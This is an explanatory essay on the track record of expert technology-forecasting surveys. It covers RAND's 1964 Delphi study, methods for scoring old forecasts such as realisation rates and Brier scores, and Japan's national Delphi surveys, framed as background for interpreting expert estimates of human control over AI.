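# The track record of expert surveys in forecasting technology, and what it means for estimates of human control over AI

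## How expert surveys turn opinions into dates and probabilities

In an expert survey on technology, the organisers ask specialists when a development will happen, or how likely it is, and condense the answers into a few figures. Governments, companies and research institutes have run such surveys since the 1960s, on subjects ranging from desalination to nuclear war. More recently, researchers have asked specialists in artificial intelligence (AI) the same kinds of questions, including whether humans will keep control of AI. Control here means that people can still correct, restrict or shut down the most capable AI systems, and still make the major decisions about their societies.

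Most readers see the result of an expert survey as one line in a report, giving the chance of losing control of AI as a percentage. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing who answered, what exactly the organisers asked and how they combined the replies. It also helps to know how earlier forecasts of this kind have fared, and there is a good deal of evidence on this because many of them have passed their dates. Readers need to know how surveys produce their figures before they can weigh that evidence.

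### The Delphi method

The best-known procedure is the Delphi survey, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers, and answer again, usually for two or more rounds. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation in California with strong ties to the US Air Force, developed it. RAND staff worked on the idea from 1948, as Dayé (2018) recounts, but published it outside RAND only in the 1960s. In an early application in 1951, RAND researchers asked seven experts by questionnaire how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to damage the United States beyond repair. Military planners needed a figure, and no experiment could provide one. One expert said 167 and another 367, according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*.

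The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) lists the drawbacks of putting experts in a room together: a forceful member can sway the others, irrelevant talk can affect the outcome, and members may conform to the prevailing view without examining it. To avoid these problems, RAND's Delphi method kept the answers anonymous, let the organisers control what each expert learned about the others' views, and expressed the group's opinion as a statistic, normally the median. Dalkey and Helmer (1963), in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, gave the aim as the most reliable consensus of opinion of a group of experts.

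A year later, in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) made a more modest case for surveying experts. They argued that governments already make decisions about schools, cities and weapons that have effects ten to fifty years ahead, and must rely on intuition because no tested theory covers such long periods. Planners may as well collect that intuition systematically, from people who know the subject. Gordon and Helmer did not claim that the resulting forecasts were reliable.

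### The 1964 study, round by round

Gordon and Helmer chose six subjects (scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons) and set up a panel for each. They approached about 150 people, of whom 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Of these, 35 worked at RAND and another 7 consulted for it, so about half the respondents had ties to the organisers' own institution. Each panel received four questionnaires, roughly two months apart, and an average of 14 or 15 members returned each one.

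In the first questionnaire, the science panellists themselves named inventions and discoveries that seemed both urgently needed and feasible within fifty years, and the organisers merged the replies into 49 items. In the second, each panellist spread 100 percentage points over a series of periods, from the next few years to after 2013, according to when they expected each item to arrive. Gordon and Helmer used these answers to work out the year by which each panellist gave the item an even chance of arriving. They then recorded the median year, with half the answers on either side, and the two quartiles, which mark off the middle half of the answers. For reliable weather forecasts, the median was 1975 and the middle half ran from 1972 to 1988.

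By the organisers' reckoning the panel now roughly agreed on ten items. The third questionnaire invited objections to those. It also returned 17 of the others, some of them in new wording, and asked anyone whose year fell well outside the group's range to say why. The fourth set out the majority view beside the minority's reasons and asked for a last estimate. On the control of heredity, for instance, dissenters had argued that doctors would need to intervene in the embryo, which they could not yet reach. On drugs that alter personality, the dissenters thought that research had barely begun and that the public would resist. Two items moved as follows, with the middle half in brackets:

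| Item | Second questionnaire | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical control of heredity | 1993 (1982–2033) | 2000 (1989–2015) | 2000 (1990–2010) |
| Use of personality-control drugs | 2050 (1984–2050) | 2000 (1980–2033) | 1983 (1980–2000) |

Gordon and Helmer changed the question between the two estimates in the second row, so the 67-year shift in the median may not reflect experts learning from one another. The first version asked about "popular use" of such drugs. The second asked about widespread and socially accepted use of non-narcotic drugs, other than alcohol, to produce specific changes in personality. Some panellists had also dropped out and others had joined. The organisers only conjectured that the more precise wording had helped to narrow the ranges, and they were even less sure what had moved the medians.

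Wording had a similar effect on the automation panel's question about intelligent machines. When the question was first asked, the upper quartile of the answers was "never". Gordon and Helmer then asked instead about a machine that comprehends standard IQ tests and scores above 150. The median answer was 1995, and the middle half of the answers ran from 1985 to 2025. After they explained that "comprehend" meant only the ability to respond to printed questions in English, the median fell to 1990 and the middle half narrowed to 1984–2000. The panel now agreed quite closely, but its estimate was wrong, since no machine in 2000 could do this.

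Across all the repeated questions, the final range of answers was typically about five-eighths as wide as the first. It remained wide for distant events. On average, the middle half of the answers spanned about as many years as there were between the survey and the median date. For an item with a median of 2000, 36 years after the survey, the middle half would run from about 1988 to 2024. Gordon and Helmer also asked some panels for the year by which they were 90% confident that an event would have happened, and this was about 1.8 times as far away as the even-chance year. A panel that gave a technology an even chance of arriving within 20 years would therefore be 90% confident only that it would arrive within about 36 years.

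The war panel gave probabilities instead of dates. Its median estimate was a 10% chance of another major war within ten years. For the chance within 25 years, Gordon and Helmer report 25% in their summary and 20% in their commentary. No third world war followed. Both figures made that the more likely outcome, so it does little to show which was more accurate.

### How the 1964 forecasts turned out

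Bauman (2020), in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, reviewed the study for RAND. She counts artificial organs, oral contraception and automatic translation among the successes, and population and the control of gravity among the failures. Her selection is informal, gives no overall score, and mostly leaves out the dates, which affect the verdicts. The panels' combined picture of 1984 included translating machines, so their existence in 2020 is a weak success. The science panel's median date for the control of gravity was 2063, so that forecast, though strange, has not yet failed.

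Some of the forecasts did badly. Gordon and Helmer's summary of the panels' forecasts included a permanent Moon base and crewed flights past Mars and Venus by 1984, and people on Mars by 2000. None of this has happened. The science panel put controlled thermonuclear power at 1986, with the middle half of its answers between 1980 and 2000, but there was still no fusion power station by 2000. The population panel expected growth to fall below the past trend and forecast 5.1 billion people for 2000, when the actual population was more than six billion. However, the median date for simple and effective fertility control, by pill or otherwise, was 1970, which looks about right.

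Many items are harder to score. Nobody can say whether reliable weather forecasts arrived by 1975 without first deciding how reliable they had to be. Gordon and Helmer conceded that many, perhaps most, of their questions were ambiguous, and that they had sometimes asked for a single date when the change was gradual.

None of this slowed the method's spread. In *The Delphi Method*, Linstone and Turoff (1975) estimated that there might already have been more than a thousand Delphi studies, many of which dealt with budgets, planning or policy and contained no forecast. The method's accuracy remained in dispute. Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, a critique from within RAND, called conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated. *US primary care in 2029*, a recent Delphi survey on machine learning in medicine, says the technique predicts more accurately than other methods.

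### Seven experts and one technology

Suppose seven experts predict when an airline will first fly passengers on a scheduled route with no pilot on board. They then see the group's median answer, the range covered by the middle half of answers, and a few anonymous reasons (cargo flights will prove the technology; passengers will refuse to board), and answer again.

| Expert | A | B | C | D | E | F | G |
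|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 2032 | 2035 | 2038 | 2040 | 2050 | 2070 | never |
| Second answer | 2035 | 2037 | 2038 | 2040 | 2045 | 2050 | never |

The median is the fourth answer, which is 2040 in both rounds, even though four people changed their answers. If we take the second and sixth of the seven answers as the quartiles, the middle half runs from 2035 to 2070 in the first round and from 2037 to 2050 in the second, so it has narrowed from 35 years to 13. Expert G's answer has not changed, but the summary no longer shows it. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a safeguard against this, in which the organisers invite people outside the middle half to defend their answers or reconsider them. This only helps if readers of the final report also see the reasons.

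A very different panel could produce the same median. If three experts say 2030, one says 2040 and three say never, the median is still 2040, although nearly half the panel thinks the flight will never happen.

A median year of 2040 also does not mean that the experts' average probability of a flight by 2040 is 50%. Suppose the three early experts in this second panel each put the probability at 70%, the middle one puts it at 50% and the three sceptics put it at zero. The average is then about 37%. A summary may report either the median of the even-chance years or the average of the probabilities, which measure different things.

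The same problem arises when respondents give percentages directly. If seven people put the chance of losing control of AI at 1, 1, 2, 5, 10, 30 and 80%, the median is 5% and the mean is about 18%. Both summaries are correct, but a reader who sees only one of them cannot tell that one respondent thinks loss of control is likely and several think it is very unlikely.

### Other kinds of expert survey

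Delphi is one form of expert elicitation, which is any structured procedure for getting dates, ranges or probabilities from experts. The other common forms differ mainly in whether participants hear from each other and whether anyone later scores their answers.

| Type | What the experts do | What comes out | Usual purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi survey | Answer, see a summary, revise | Median year or rating, middle half, reasons | Long-range planning, setting research priorities |
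| One-off survey | Answer once, separately | Median or mean, and the spread of opinion | A picture of what a field believes at one moment |
| Scenario-based survey | Read one or more described futures and judge them | A probability for each, or a list of consequences | Preparing for several possible outcomes |
| Forecasting tournament | Answer dated questions, often updating as news comes in | Probabilities, and a score for each participant | Finding out who forecasts well, and how |
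| Repeated panel | Answer the same questions at intervals | A series of medians or probabilities | Following how opinion shifts with events |

A one-off survey is cheap and can include hundreds or thousands of people, but they answer without hearing any objections. Scenario-based surveys often yield a conditional forecast, which is a probability that assumes something else happens first. An expert might put the probability of losing control of AI at 20% if companies build a certain kind of system by 2035. The overall probability also depends on how likely the expert thinks such a system is and on the risk if nobody builds one. If the system has an even chance of being built and the risk without it is 4%, the overall probability is 12%. How the scenario is described can also affect the estimate.

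Tournaments test forecasters most directly, because their questions have deadlines and the organisers can compare each probability with what happened. People who do well over many questions are called superforecasters. This method requires most of the questions to close within months or a few years. If a tournament also includes a question about 2100, its organisers can report what people with good short-range records think, but they cannot yet check the answer. A repeated panel has some of the same advantage, since its older near-term forecasts can be checked while it is still running, and a shift in its median shows that events have surprised at least some participants. In practice organisers mix these forms, so a survey's label is a poor guide to what its participants did.

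### Forecasting and foresight

Many organisers now call their work foresight and say they aim to shape policy, not to predict. *Shaping the Future* (Cuhls, 2016) is a study of Japan's national surveys by a researcher who runs such projects in Germany. It describes forecasting as an extrapolated view of one selected topic, and foresight as a structured debate about several possible futures among the people who will have to act on them. Cuhls regards directly checking the "predictions" as nonsense because nobody can predict the future, though the same article reports what share of the topics in the early Japanese surveys came true. She objects to such counts because a government may respond to a survey by ending its support for a technology, so a forecast can fail as a result of successful policy.

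This view goes back to Gordon and Helmer, who described their aim as mapping possible futures rather than predicting a single one. The National Research Council likewise holds that a forecast succeeds if it leads to better decisions, whether or not it is accurate. For practical reasons, futurists also struggle to say how accurate their forecasts are. The 2009 article *How accurate are your forecasts* explains that clients often own the forecasts and keep them private, and that nobody has much incentive to revisit a forecast after the client has acted on it.

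These are good reasons to ask for more than accuracy from a survey, but a stated date should still be right. If a ministry in 1964 had planned its power stations around fusion arriving in 1986, the date would have influenced its decision and made it worse. Organisers who think the year is unimportant can leave it out. Judging a survey by its usefulness also requires hindsight, since, as the National Research Council admits, one can judge a decision only by looking back.

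The effect of policy is a more serious difficulty, but policy can help a forecast come true as well as hinder it. Cuhls gives the example of Japanese ministries that used the survey results to steer companies towards the fax machine in 1972. Anyone checking a forecast can ask whether support was given or withdrawn.

Gordon and Helmer also showed that a forecast can be correct even if it influences the event it predicts. Let *f*(*x*) be the probability of an event once the organisers have announced a probability of *x*. They need a value for which *f*(*x*) = *x*. Suppose that the chance of a war is 30% if nobody publishes a forecast, and that each percentage point in a published forecast prompts precautions that lower the chance by half a point. Announcing 30% would lower the chance to 15%, making the forecast wrong. The correct forecast is 20%, because announcing it would lower the chance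 to that same figure.

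## How to score an old forecast

Scoring a panel's old forecasts means comparing them with what happened and turning the results into a figure. The same forecasts can score well or badly depending on the method. In *How feasible is long-range forecasting?*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2019) reviewed past evaluations of forecasts made ten or more years ahead and found it difficult to learn much of value from them. He found that the evaluations rarely show whether long-range forecasting succeeds or fails, mostly for reasons that a reader can check.

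### Making the statement testable

Some old forecasts need almost no interpretation. One of Muehlhauser's examples for Open Philanthropy is a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would be at 380 parts per million by 2000, which anyone can compare with the measurements. Another is harder to score. It is a 1964 forecast that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would come into use between 1971 and 1991. The internet reached thousands, millions and billions of people in different decades, so whether the forecast came true depends on how the scorer interprets "wide".

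The futurist Andy Hines ran into the same problem in *How accurate are your forecasts*, where he graded 107 forecasts for 2025 that he and two colleagues had published in the 1990s. One forecast was that machine learning would "mimic or surpass" human learning. Hines thought mimicking was on track but surpassing was not, and he marked the forecast down because he required both. It would have passed if he had read "or" in its ordinary sense.

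The scorer also has to decide what counts as a technology's arrival. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, scored 81 statements from the 1990s about land warfare in 2020. They counted a technology as available if any developed country had built and qualified a working system, put one on sale, or begun using one, even experimentally. They didn't apply the harder test of widespread use because, they reasoned, armies often wait for a military need before adopting a technology. They also removed the forecasters' caveats, so "Technology X may be available by 2020 if research on Z goes well" became "X will be available by 2020". If the research on Z then stalled, the rewritten statement counts as an error even though the original would not.

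A precise forecast can still be hard to check. A 1967 forecast put the number of people aged 14 and over in the United States in 2000 at about 232 million. According to Open Philanthropy, the researchers who tried to check it found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted only people aged 15 and over.

Forecasters can deal with vague wording in advance by naming a judge. One question on the forecasting site Metaculus was whether either of two groups would have "fairly convincing evidence" by the end of 2018 that its new nuclear technology produced excess heat. Two named people would settle the question, and three physicists would vote if they disagreed. Participants were therefore forecasting the judges' opinions as well as the technology. Muehlhauser thinks this approach is often too expensive. It also doesn't help with scoring a vague statement that was made in 1964.

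### Partial success and late arrival

Suppose a panel in 1990 listed 100 developments with a year for each, and all those years have passed. Judges find that 25 developments have fully happened, 40 have partly happened and 35 have not happened. The realisation rate, which is the share of forecast developments that judges later consider to have happened, is 25% if only full realisation counts and 65% if partial realisation counts too. Suppose also that only 12 of the 25 fully realised developments arrived within five years of the year the panel gave.

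| What counts as a success | Realisation rate |
|---|---|
| Fully or partly realised, at any date | 65% |
| Fully realised, with half credit for partly realised | 45% |
| Fully realised, at any date | 25% |
| Fully realised, within five years of the forecast year | 12% |

All four figures describe the same panel. The rates for Japan's national surveys also depend on whether partial realisation counts.

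The choice matters less for the military forecasts, because most of them were either entirely right or entirely wrong. Kott and Perconti let their judges give partial credit, and the average over the 81 statements was 76%. When they counted every statement that earned at least half credit as correct, the figure was 81%. It rose to 89% when they counted every statement that pointed to a field where research had advanced and investment continued, although a technology can pass that test without existing. *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (Kott and Perconti, 2025), a later summary for the NATO Defense College, puts the accuracy at "76% or better". A stricter count of their data gives a lower figure, since only 59 of the 81 statements, or 73%, earned more than half credit.

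A five-year window is a much looser test of a forecast made six years ahead than of one made thirty years ahead. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) used a proportional window instead. As Kott and Perconti describe it, an event had to occur within 30% of the forecast's time horizon on either side of the stated year. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 would pass if the event came between 1997 and 2003, and one made in 1990 for 2020 if it came between 2011 and 2029.

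The scorer also has to decide whether early arrival counts as an error. If someone in 1990 forecast a device for 2020 and shops were selling it by 1995, the forecast is right if scored as "by 2020" but wrong if scored as "around 2020". A follow-up study commissioned by Open Philanthropy treated every old forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. Muehlhauser found that this led to some odd verdicts, and he advised readers not to draw major conclusions from the study.

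Some scorers grade forecasts before their target date. In 2009, Hines graded his 107 forecasts for 2025. In *How accurate are your forecasts* he rated 71 of them, or 66%, as on track, but only four as already happening, so his ratings were mostly new forecasts about the old ones. He rated as on track a forecast that energy use per person in advanced nations would fall to 66% of its 1990 level, although he wrote that this would not happen if present trends continued. He compared his 66% on-track rate with the 68% that another futurist, Edward Cornish, had found for 34 forecasts from 1967, but Cornish had counted hits and misses after thirty years.

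### Choosing the judges

Hines also asked fellow members of a futurists' association to grade the same 107 forecasts. They gave an average of 3.42 out of 5, compared with his 4.05, and he gave higher scores than they did in eight of the nine categories. He thought they would raise their scores if he could explain his reasoning. He may be right, but we would also expect a person grading his own work to think so.

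Independent judges can also disagree about whether a forecast came true. For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), Richard Albright asked eight experts to rate 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had listed in a 1967 book as very likely by 2000. Muehlhauser (2016) describes the procedure in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*. On the judges' scale, 1 meant a truly remarkable prediction that had materialised, 2 a good one that had materialised, 3 "not yet", and 4 and 5 degrees of error. A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45% met that standard. The judges differed greatly in how many forecasts they thought had come true. They agreed on direct satellite broadcasts to homes but disagreed on items such as new techniques for keeping fit.

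Scoring by the average rating can decide a close case. If seven judges rate a forecast 2 and one rates it 3, the average is 2.125 and the forecast fails, although seven of the eight think it came true. If four judges rate it 1 and four rate it 3, the average is 2 and it passes, although half think it has not happened yet.

When assessments conflicted, Kott and Perconti went with the prevailing view rather than an average, but gave extra weight to the judges they considered most knowledgeable and to clear published evidence. Their ten judges were all senior civilian scientists employed by the US Army. They knew the subject well, but the Army uses such forecasts to plan its research. A second panel from outside the Army would have shown whether this affected the result.

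### Scoring probabilities

A realisation rate does not reflect how confident the forecasters were. Getting half of one's forecasts right is a poor result for someone who was 90% sure of each, but a good one for someone who was 50% sure. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies. If a forecaster is well calibrated, events they call 10% likely happen about one time in ten. In his work for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser found that long-range forecasters usually did not say how confident they were, or used words such as "likely" that mean very different things to different readers.

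Sometimes a scorer can infer how confident a forecaster was. Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on their list. They would have bet on a second list, of less likely innovations, at odds between one to five and five to one, or probabilities between 17% and 83%. Muehlhauser argues that they must therefore have put each item on the main list above 83%. About 45% of those items were judged accurate, so on this reading they were hugely overconfident. He admits that their wording allows a milder reading, under which they would still be overconfident, but less so.

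Even-chance dates, like those in RAND's 1964 study, are probabilities too. If a panel is well calibrated, about half of its topics should have happened by their median years, so a rate of 50% is a good result. If only 25% have happened by then, the panel was too optimistic, and if 65% have, it was somewhat too cautious. Deciding whether to count partly realised topics can therefore change the direction of the error as well as its size.

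When forecasters do state probabilities, the usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*p* − *o*)²

Here *N* is the number of forecasts, *p* is the probability given to an event, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 10 events a 30% chance, and 3 of them happen. The three that happened contribute 0.7² = 0.49 each, and the other seven contribute 0.3² = 0.09 each. The total is 2.10, which divided by 10 gives a score of 0.21. Someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25, whatever happens.

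The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the score for weather forecasts, and the example of 3 in 10 comes from his 1950 paper, *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. The constant 30% forecast scores 0.42 there because Brier added the squared gaps for rain and for no rain, which makes his scores twice the modern ones. The real forecasts for those ten occasions scored 0.19, or about 0.10 on today's scale, which is much better than the constant forecast.

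Brier wanted a score that gave forecasters no reason to report a probability they did not believe. A forecaster who thinks rain is 70% likely expects a score of 0.21 if she says so, and a worse score of 0.30 if she claims to be certain. Some of the studies Muehlhauser examined used scores without this property, so forecasters could improve their score by exaggerating.

A good score needs more than calibration. In the next table, three of ten events happen again.

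| Forecaster | Forecasts | Calibrated? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 30% for all ten | Yes | 0.21 |
| Ben | 50% for all ten | No | 0.25 |
| Carla | 60% for five events, of which three happen; 0% for the other five | Yes | 0.12 |
| David | 70% for the three that happen; 50% for the other seven | No | 0.20 |

Ana is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. Carla's forecasts are both calibrated and informative. David distinguishes the events best, but his score is barely better than Ana's because his probabilities are too close to 50%. Someone who noticed this pattern over many forecasts could correct his probabilities, whereas improving Ana's would require new information about the events.

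Weather researchers call these two qualities reliability and resolution. The World Meteorological Organization's online guide, *WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research*, lists them as two of the three parts of the Brier score. The third is the uncertainty of the events, which here is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The score equals this uncertainty plus the calibration error minus the resolution, so Carla's score is 0.21 + 0 − 0.09 = 0.12.

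### Choosing a baseline

In the 1880s John Finley, who forecast tornadoes in the United States, claimed an accuracy of between 95.6% and 98.6%. According to NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, only 100 of his 2,803 forecasts called for a tornado, and he would have been right 98.2% of the time if he had never forecast one. Always forecasting "no tornado" is a baseline, a simple rule that a forecaster should beat. Finley's high percentage of correct forecasts didn't reveal his weakness or the skill he did have. By one measure in *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a worked example from Australian weather researchers at CAWCR, his forecasts were a 36% improvement on random chance.

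Probability forecasts are usually compared with a baseline using a skill score, which is 1 minus the forecaster's Brier score divided by the baseline's. Measured against Ana's constant 30%, Carla has a skill of 1 − 0.12/0.21, or about 43%. But a fair baseline uses only what people knew when the panel answered, and nobody could have known then that exactly 3 of the 10 events would happen. If past records had suggested 20%, a constant forecast of 20% would have scored 0.22. The rarer an event is, the easier it is to get a good Brier score without skill, which is a serious problem for forecasts of unprecedented events.

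A scorer can compare a forecast with several baselines, including no change, the continuation of a trend, the base rate (how often similar events happened in the past) and a poll of educated non-specialists. Random choice also works when every question has a fixed set of answers, as in the thousands of expert forecasts collected by the political scientist Philip Tetlock. A random guess would be right half the time on a question with two possible answers and a third of the time on one with three. Open Philanthropy found that old long-range exercises rarely allow such comparisons. For example, nobody polled other informed people in 1967 about Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations.

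This is the main weakness of the 65% in the invented example. If the 1990 panel chose its own topics, as RAND's science panel did, it probably listed only things it expected to happen. Someone who knew nothing and answered "yes" to all 100 would also have scored 65%. Suppose the panel had also listed 100 developments it expected not to happen, and 60 of those had happened. The panel would have shown almost no ability to tell which developments would happen, but its realisation rate would still be 65%.

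### Which forecasts enter the count

A realisation rate also leaves out whatever the panel failed to foresee. The WMO guide illustrates this with a hypothetical year of rain forecasts. Rain fell on 82 of the 120 days when forecasters had predicted it, a success rate of 68%, but it also fell on 23 days when they had not. Counting such misses is harder for technology, because nobody has a complete list of what was invented. Kott and Perconti did not try to count them, and regard this omission as perhaps the most profound limitation of their study.

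Dropping the topics that judges cannot decide is reasonable, but it changes the rate. If 20 of the 1990 panel's 35 failures were too vague to judge and the scorer removed them, the rate would rise from 65% to 81% (65 out of 80). If the scorer instead removed 20 of the partly realised topics, the rate would fall to 56%. Even an organisation that checks its own forecasts may leave many unscored. Open Philanthropy had 1,345 predictions ready for scoring in March 2022 and had judged 743 of them true or false. Many of the overdue predictions were waiting for a grant to come up for renewal. If successful grants come up for renewal more often than failed ones, the judged predictions will look better than the rest.

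A scorer who excludes forecasts that failed because of policy should also exclude those that policy helped come true. If the scorer excludes ten of the 1990 panel's failed forecasts because governments prevented the predicted developments, the success rate rises to 72%. If the scorer also excludes ten successes that happened because ministries followed the survey, it falls to 69%.

The most selective way to score old forecasts is to recall a few famous ones. Muehlhauser notes that people who believe in long-range forecasting tend to list old forecasts that look prescient, while sceptics list embarrassing ones. In 2014 the press widely praised forecasts that the novelist Isaac Asimov had made fifty years earlier, but Kott and Perconti knew of nobody who had scored them systematically.

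Two of Muehlhauser's other criticisms apply even when the scoring is careful. First, many forecasters had little incentive to be accurate. As far as he could tell, nobody from even the best-known long-range studies went back to check the forecasts. Second, if one method scores better than another, its users may have had easier questions or known more. Assigning people to methods at random can rule this out, but very few studies did so.

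Muehlhauser's last concern is whether results from one setting apply to another. He thinks Tetlock's work largely avoids the other problems, because the questions were precise and had a fixed set of possible answers. But when Tetlock published his main results in 2005, only a few of his ten-year forecasts had come due. The forecasts he called "long-term" mostly looked three to five years ahead, whereas Open Philanthropy wanted to know about forecasts over ten years or more.

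## What national Delphi surveys got right and wrong

Japan has surveyed experts about the future of technology roughly every five years since 1971, and has later checked their forecasts. *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (Yokoo, 2011) describes this as the only uninterrupted series of its kind in the world. Yokoo worked at the National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP), the government institute that has run the surveys since the fifth one, so the article is not an independent assessment.

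Each survey is a list of "topics", which are one-sentence descriptions of developments such as the practical use of treatments that stop cancer from spreading. Experts rate the importance of each topic and say when they expect it to happen. After a second round, the median answer becomes the forecast year. The surveys look about thirty years ahead and cover most of science and technology. The first had 644 topics, and the fifth had 1,149 topics and 2,385 respondents. NISTEP's invitation to the twelfth survey (2024) lists about 836 topics in eight fields, with a horizon of 2055.

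### How the first five surveys turned out

A little under twenty years after each survey, groups of experts sorted its topics into fully realised, partly realised and not realised. The Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey*, by a Japanese research organisation, gives the results:

| Survey | Topics | Judged in | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
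|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (1971) | 644 | 1989 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| Second (1977) | 656 | 1994 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| Third (1982) | 800 | 1999 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| Fourth (1987) | 1,071 | 2004 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| Fifth (1992) | 1,149 | 2009 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

Yokoo found that about 70% of the topics in these five surveys had been fully or partly realised by the end of 2009, when the first survey was almost forty years old. In the table, the total after about twenty years is nearly the same, at 71% when each survey is weighted by its number of topics. Only 18% of topics were fully realised, so most of the experts' successes were partial.

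The judges could call a topic partly realised if some of it had happened, or if it had happened from some points of view but not others. They were sometimes very generous. One topic in the 1992 survey, forecast for 2016, was that humanity would help balance the earth's heat budget by using natural energy and giving off less waste heat. At the end of 2009 the judges marked it as partly realised, and therefore early, although the planet was still gaining heat. They gave the same mark to space tourism around the earth and to an explanation of ageing that doctors could use in anti-ageing therapy.

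Realisation rates also differed by field. They were high for environment, safety, health and life science if partial realisation counted, and information and communications technology had a high rate of full realisation. Transport and energy had low rates. Topics that the experts expected sooner were more likely to have been realised than those they expected later, so the forecast years were somewhat informative. Topics that the experts considered unimportant tended not to be realised, with exceptions, notably in information technology.

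### Whether the dates were right

None of these percentages measures whether a topic happened on time. The judges did not compare forecast years with actual ones because, Yokoo explains, it is sometimes hard to say exactly when a development arrived.

The fifth survey allows a rough check of the dates as a group. Slightly more than half of the life science topics had forecast years no later than 2010, so they were due by the time of the judging. Experts usually forecast longer waits for life science and medicine than for other fields, so probably more than half of the whole list was due. If the median years were well calibrated, at least half of the due topics would have happened, or more than a quarter of the list. The judges found that only 10% had fully happened, which suggests that the experts were much too optimistic. But if partly realised topics count, the figure is 68%, and the experts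 look too cautious.

Yokoo reports that when each of the first five surveys was judged, between 20% and 30% of the topics forecast for a later date had already happened, fully or partly. The share was much higher in life science, where 29 of the 46 topics forecast for after 2010 in the fifth survey had happened early. In energy and in space there were only one or two. Yokoo thinks experts in life science may have assumed too readily that anything difficult must take a long time.

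This evidence of excessive caution is weaker than it looks. Yokoo lists thirteen topics from the fifth survey that arrived more than five years early, but the judges had marked all thirteen as only partly realised. One was artificial intelligence that mimics the brain's thought process, which the experts had forecast for 2017. The technology of 2009 could satisfy that description only on a loose reading. Another was a direct brain-computer interface, forecast for 2020, which early laboratory devices could reasonably be said to have partly realised.

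### Forecasts that moved and forecasts that held

Some topics appeared in successive surveys, so we can see how the experts changed their dates when a development failed to arrive. The next table gives the forecast years for two of these topics. The cancer topic has two dates in some surveys because it appeared under both medicine and life science.

| Survey | Preventing the spread of cancer | Urban traffic control system |
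|---|---|---|
| 1971 | not listed | 1983 |
| 1977 | 1993 | 1996 |
| 1982 | 1999 and 2003 | 1997 |
| 1987 | 2002 and 2005 | 1998 |
| 1992 | 2007 and 2011 | 2003 |

In 1977 the experts thought that a way to stop cancer from spreading was 16 years away. Fifteen years later they thought it was 15 to 19 years away. The ninth survey, published in 2010, put the development of a suitable drug at 2023 and its general use in clinics at 2032. Each survey gave a definite year with a fairly narrow range of answers around it, but across the surveys the date moved about one year later for every year that passed. Forecasts for the same development in the same survey also differed by three or four years depending on the field in which it was listed, which gives a useful measure of noise.

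The forecast date for the traffic system moved less steadily, jumping 13 years between the first two surveys and changing only slightly after that. The judging of whether it had been realised could also be uneven. The 1971 version required a system in cities of more than a million people. The 1982 version was harder to meet because it required wide use in cities of more than half a million, yet it is the only version that Yokoo's list marks as partly realised.

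Solar cells show how much a forecast can depend on one detail. Experts in the first survey expected materials that convert more than 20% of sunlight into electricity by 1984, and those in the third expected cells of amorphous silicon, a cheaper and less efficient material, to pass 8% by 1990. The judges counted both as realised. The organisers then asked about large cells of amorphous silicon with an efficiency above 20%. Experts forecast these for 1998 in the fourth survey and for 2004 in the fifth, but the cells did not arrive. By the ninth survey the organisers had stopped specifying the material, and the forecast date was 2019.

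The best-known miss in the other direction is cloning. In February 1997 scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned from an adult animal's cell. Shortly before, the experts in the sixth survey had forecast the cloning of livestock from such cells for 2015. The experts of 1971 knew far less biology but came much closer, forecasting a similar technique for laboratory animals for 2000. One example cannot show that knowledge makes forecasts worse. Yokoo sees missing such a breakthrough as a typical weakness of Delphi surveys, because the median doesn't reflect the few people who expect a sudden advance.

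The surveys were most accurate about how people would use computer networks, though none of the experts mentioned the internet by name. In 1971 they forecast a worldwide system for booking transport and hotels by 1980 and direct access to overseas databanks by 1987. In 1987 they forecast a nationwide exchange for second-hand goods by 1994, and in 1992 they forecast electronic libraries of text, pictures and film by 2005. Yokoo counts all of these forecasts as at least partly realised.

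Other forecasts failed outright. Experts in the fifth survey expected several of the most important topics to be realized by 2009, including an HIV vaccine (2003), an average five-year cancer survival rate above 70% (2003), extensive industrial use of room-temperature superconductors (2008) and disposal of solidified high-level nuclear waste (2009). They also expected that programmers would be able to write large software systems quickly and without errors by 2009.

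### Why the failures failed

The judges also gave a reason for each unrealised topic. Technical difficulty was the most common reason overall, and in medicine and health it accounted for more than three quarters of the failures. Cost mattered more in energy, transport, construction, space and marine technology. In the first two surveys, which had more topics about society, the judges more often blamed social obstacles or a lack of demand.

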